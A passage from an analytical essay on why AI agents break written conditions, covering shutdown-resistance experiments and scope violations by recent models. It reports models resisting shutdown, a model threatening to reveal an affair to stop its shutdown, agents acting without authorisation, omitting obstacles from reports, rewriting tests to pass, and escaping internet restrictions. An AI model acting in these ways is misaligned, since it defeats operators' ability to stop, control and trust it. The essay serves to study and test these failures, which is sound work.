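Gillen's distinction answers the objection in principle, but it leaves the designer with a difficult choice. People can't list everything they want, which is why they need the test. A check on the kettle helps because it catches strange plans that break no written rule. If the designer removes all such checks, fewer good plans fail but more bad ones pass. Keeping them is reasonable when a person can review and approve rejected plans, since a false alarm then only wastes some time. If false alarms are frequent, though, designers will be tempted to loosen the checks.

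### What has become of the idea

Gillen published the proposal in January 2025, saying that he had found no earlier discussion of it and that it probably had fatal flaws. It seems to have had little direct follow-up. His later post on corrigibility doesn't return to the scheme, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which also uses shutdown as a safeguard, doesn't cite it. The arguments for and against it are still those in the original post and its comments, which include no formal proof or experiment.

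One reason may be that nobody can yet build it as described. Gillen says that developers would have to understand an AI well enough to find and modify its beliefs and goals, and in a later post he describes language models as a jumble of beliefs, heuristics, goals and algorithms. Developers can tell such a model to stop if its goal seems faulty, but they can't insert h into its world model or control what it knows while it imagines a plan. They can still use the simpler part of the proposal by holding back some of their requirements and checking the model's plan against them before letting it act.

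## How language-model agents follow written conditions

Most agents in use today are language models that receive their conditions in plain words, such as "stop if someone tells you to", "act only if the user has authorised it" or "keep working until the tests pass". When such an agent breaks its condition, it is often hard to tell why.

Suppose a coding agent is told to keep working until the tests pass, but it stops while the program is still broken. It may have misread the condition, perhaps by taking "the tests" to mean only those for the file it edited. It may have misjudged whether the condition held because it looked at yesterday's results. Or it may have made the condition true by rewriting a test so that the broken program passes. In these three cases, the agent gives the operator the same report, that the tests pass. The agent may also have disobeyed by stopping when it knew the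 tests still failed.

A tester can separate the first three explanations by changing one thing at a time and watching how often the agent fails.

| Change to the test | If the agent misread | If it misjudged | If it steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the condition more precisely | Fewer failures | Little change | Depends on whether the new wording changes its goal |
| Show clearly whether the condition holds | Little change | Fewer failures | Little change |
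| Remove what it gains from one branch | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures |

The main experiments on shutdown instructions mostly use the first change. It is the easiest to make, but new wording can alter the agent's goal as well as how it understands the condition.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. In Thorstad's account of the study, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

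Those rates don't show models breaking a written condition, because the models learned that a shutdown would interrupt their task but weren't told to allow it. In other versions of the prompt, telling them to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When also told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

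The second wording is the most informative for Grok 4. If the model had resisted only because it didn't know whether the shutdown or the maths mattered more, that wording should have removed that uncertainty, but its resistance rate fell by just five percentage points. The rates alone can't show whether Grok 4 doubted that the shutdown was real or understood the instruction and gave more weight to finishing the maths.

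The rates also depend on both willingness and skill, because a model that tried to continue and failed would not count as resisting. This may partly explain why the most capable models had the highest rates. Even 2% is high for a stop instruction. If the outcomes are independent, an agent that receives 50 such instructions has a 64% chance of resisting at least one.

### Clearer wording

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next step was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The table shows Gemini's results over 1,000 runs of each version.

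| What the model learned about shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The notice only | 7% |
| The notice, after an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The notice, after an instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus the news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A notice that came only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The two OpenAI models also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs per model. But at the 95% confidence level, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and 500 runs with up to about 0.6%.

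Some of the original failures were clearly misreadings. Gemini sometimes sent no command because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. This counted as non-compliance, so the clearer instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems.

Gemini's written reasoning also contains signs of misjudgement. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply after seeing only the notice, it wondered whether the notice was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. Adding the plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced failures with no sign of this doubt from about 620 to fewer than 20. Failures with doubt fell only from about 310 to 140, and made up 89% of those that remained. So the instruction mostly resolved the conflict between the two tasks, but helped less when the model suspected a trick. These counts are approximate because another copy of Gemini classified the runs and people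 checked only a sample. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually influenced it.

The strongest wording removed both kinds of failure. A model told to put shutdown before everything else doesn't need to decide whether the notice is real, because the instruction applies either way. This suggests that people who write conditions should specify what the agent should do if it suspects a test, as well as which instruction comes first.

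Thorstad takes these results as evidence that clear, well-explained requests can prevent resistance, and he counts the planned replacement as an explanation that helped. But the researchers added the replacement to raise the stakes, in case it provoked a wish to survive. Compliance had already reached 100% without it, so the result shows only that the threat of replacement didn't reduce compliance in this setting, not that giving reasons helps.

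The DeepMind team also did not test Grok 4, the one model for which Schlatter and colleagues' clearer instructions had mostly failed. When the team tried some of their improved wordings in its own version of the task, they worked less well than the wordings it had written itself. Instructions that look equally clear to a person can therefore have different effects, and a designer may have to test them to find out which works.

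### Finishing the task or avoiding shutdown

Neither team thinks a drive to survive explains these results. The last row of the table supports their view, since a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would also have had a reason to resist after finishing the maths.

But the same row is also consistent with steering. An agent with branching utility that values finished work above an early stop would produce this pattern, because it gains from preventing shutdown only until the work is done. The strongest wording may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have changed which outcome the agent was trying to reach, so that finishing the maths was no longer worth a breach.

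Why a model fails to follow a shutdown instruction matters when an operator hasn't foreseen a conflict between the task and some other limit. If models merely misunderstand the instruction, the problem should shrink as their comprehension improves. If they pursue the assigned task by whatever means the instructions don't exclude, an instruction about shutdown protects only the shutdown, and the operator needs another instruction for every other limit the task might conflict with. A tester could distinguish these explanations by keeping the wording fixed and varying how much of the task remains when the shutdown notice arrives. A model that misreads the instruction should fail about as often with one problem left as with fifty, while a model that is trying to finish the task should fail more often with fifty.

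Thorstad also urges caution because the results come from a single task that involved no serious harm. He adds that most of the trouble came from one model, whose safety record was already poor, and that the results for the other twelve could be evidence against widespread resistance. This second point is fair for the versions with an explicit instruction. But in the versions without one, all three of the most capable models usually resisted, and operators often forget to include instructions.

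An experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad also discusses, gives clearer evidence of steering. Anthropic's Claude 4 model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The condition depended on a person's decision, and the model tried to change that decision. Misreading an instruction can't easily explain the threat, but misjudgement could still partly explain it if the model suspected that the emails were fictional.

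These models all date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors. Most of the recent evidence comes from broader tests of whether agents stay within their authority.

### Staying within authorised scope

A limit on an agent's authority is a conditional instruction to take a step if the user has authorised it, and otherwise to ask or stop. OpenAI's models have not improved steadily at following such limits. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that in coding tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI reports in the next generation's card that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received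 about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

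An agent that goes ahead without asking hasn't changed whether the condition is met, because it still lacks authorisation. It may have misread the original request as covering the extra step, wrongly guessed that the user had already agreed to it, or known the limit and ignored it. The dishonesty is slight evidence against the first two explanations, since an agent that believes it has permission has less reason to conceal what it did. But it isn't clear from either report whether the two faults occurred in the same runs, or how often either occurred.

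GPT-6.2 followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two versions of GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This fault is closer to steering than going ahead without permission is, because an operator who doesn't hear about an obstacle is more likely to approve the next step, so the omission can change whether the condition holds. To show that an agent omits obstacles to get approval, a tester would have to compare reports that lead to a decision with reports that nobody will act on.

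OpenAI now tests some of these behaviours separately. Its system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has different headings for obeying restrictions, respecting automatic review and respecting warnings. This is useful because an agent might obey a limit in its original instructions but ignore a warning that arrives halfway through the job.

### When the tests disagree

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, but outside tests don't entirely match that ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

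Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's simulation covered a large number of internal coding tasks, in which serious breaches may be rare, while the institute looked at a particular kind of attack. A more capable model will also succeed at attacks that a weaker one tries but fails to carry out, so its rate of successful attacks can rise even if it doesn't attempt them more often. As with the shutdown experiment, a fair comparison would count attempts separately from successes.

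Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its results for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that if scores stay similar from one model to the next, developers are losing ground. That seems right for good scores, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In the shutdown experiment, though, Gemini behaved worse when it suspected that it was solving a puzzle. Testers therefore have to find out whether recognising a test makes a model look better or worse than it would in ordinary work.

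Incidents outside planned tests show that agents do break conditions, but they reveal even less about why. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot while it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The reports don't include the agent's instructions about the internet, so they don't show whether it misread one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for models in research, close monitoring when staff use them and further safeguards after release. These protections don't depend on why a model broke a condition, which is an advantage while the cause remains uncertain.

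### Asking too much and asking too little

Developers could reduce unauthorised steps by training agents to stop whenever they are in doubt. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that a model that keeps strictly within scope may also give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this "model laziness". The approval example involves a similar trade-off between false alarms and unauthorised jobs. If a developer rewards persistence without also measuring breaches, the agent may finish more tasks but become less likely to ask for approval when it should.

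OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the revised version a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and use other evidence about what its author wants. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. If people might not endorse their own request on reflection, the model should check with them.

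This guidance addresses misreading most directly. It ranks instructions by their source, but that ranking can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same user, such as "solve these problems" and "allow yourself to be shut down". The revision also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which users can't override, to a level they can override. A limit on side effects now holds only if the user hasn't lifted it, and the agent has to judge whether a general request such as "do whatever it takes" lifts it. thezvi regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.

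### Conditional goals that nobody wrote

Training may also give an agent a conditional goal that its developers never intended. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals Agent-3 might have. Agent-3 is a fictional automated research engineer in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. One possibility is a weighted compromise, in which the agent balances several goals all the time. Another is an if-else compromise, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one in the rest.

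In Kokotajlo's example, Agent-3 thinks of itself as following its developers' written rules, but has persuaded itself that the best way to do so is usually to pursue whatever is rewarded in training. It ignores the rules in 95% of situations, but follows them even at the expense of reward in the 5% where they explicitly forbid or require something.

A small experiment shows how training can produce a goal of this form. Researchers trained a neural network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The network learned to head for that corner first and then look for the cheese there. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. This two-part goal and "get the cheese" led to the same behaviour in every training maze, so training did not favour "get the cheese".

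An agent with an if-else goal behaves differently from one that weighs its goals against each other. Kokotajlo compares the if-else agent to a company that maximises profit but would switch to relief work if a disaster struck nearby. This company does nothing about disasters until one strikes nearby, whereas a company that always gave some weight to relief would donate money or prepare in advance. Similarly, an if-else agent might obey a shutdown instruction once it arrives but do nothing beforehand to keep the means of shutdown working.

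Kokotajlo and two colleagues guessed how likely two kinds of compromise were to feature prominently in the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary system. Their estimates were 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises, and 40%, 90% and 80% for weighted compromises. Each forecaster's figures can add up to more than 100% because both kinds may be present. Kokotajlo says the forecasters are extremely uncertain.

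The shutdown results fit an if-else goal like the one in the 95% example. An agent that obeys only explicit prohibitions would finish the maths when the wording left room for doubt, and shut down when it left none. But the results fit just as well if the agent simply misread the instructions. A tester could compare the two explanations by writing some vague instructions that let the agent finish its task if misread, and others that make it stop early if misread. An agent that merely misreads should make both kinds of mistake, while an agent with the if-else goal should mostly make the kind that lets it finish.

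The if-else goal would also give the agent a condition it could influence. If explicit rules bind the agent and vague ones don't, it can pursue its usual goal more successfully while the rules stay vague, so it has a reason not to ask what they mean. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to ask for permission is compatible with this and with much simpler explanations. Whether an agent would avoid asking for this reason depends on how separate its two goals are. Kokotajlo's company doesn't think about disasters until one happens, so it wouldn't try to avoid hearing about them. An agent that used its present goal to judge whether it wanted a clear answer would avoid the question, like the agent in *Cake or death*.
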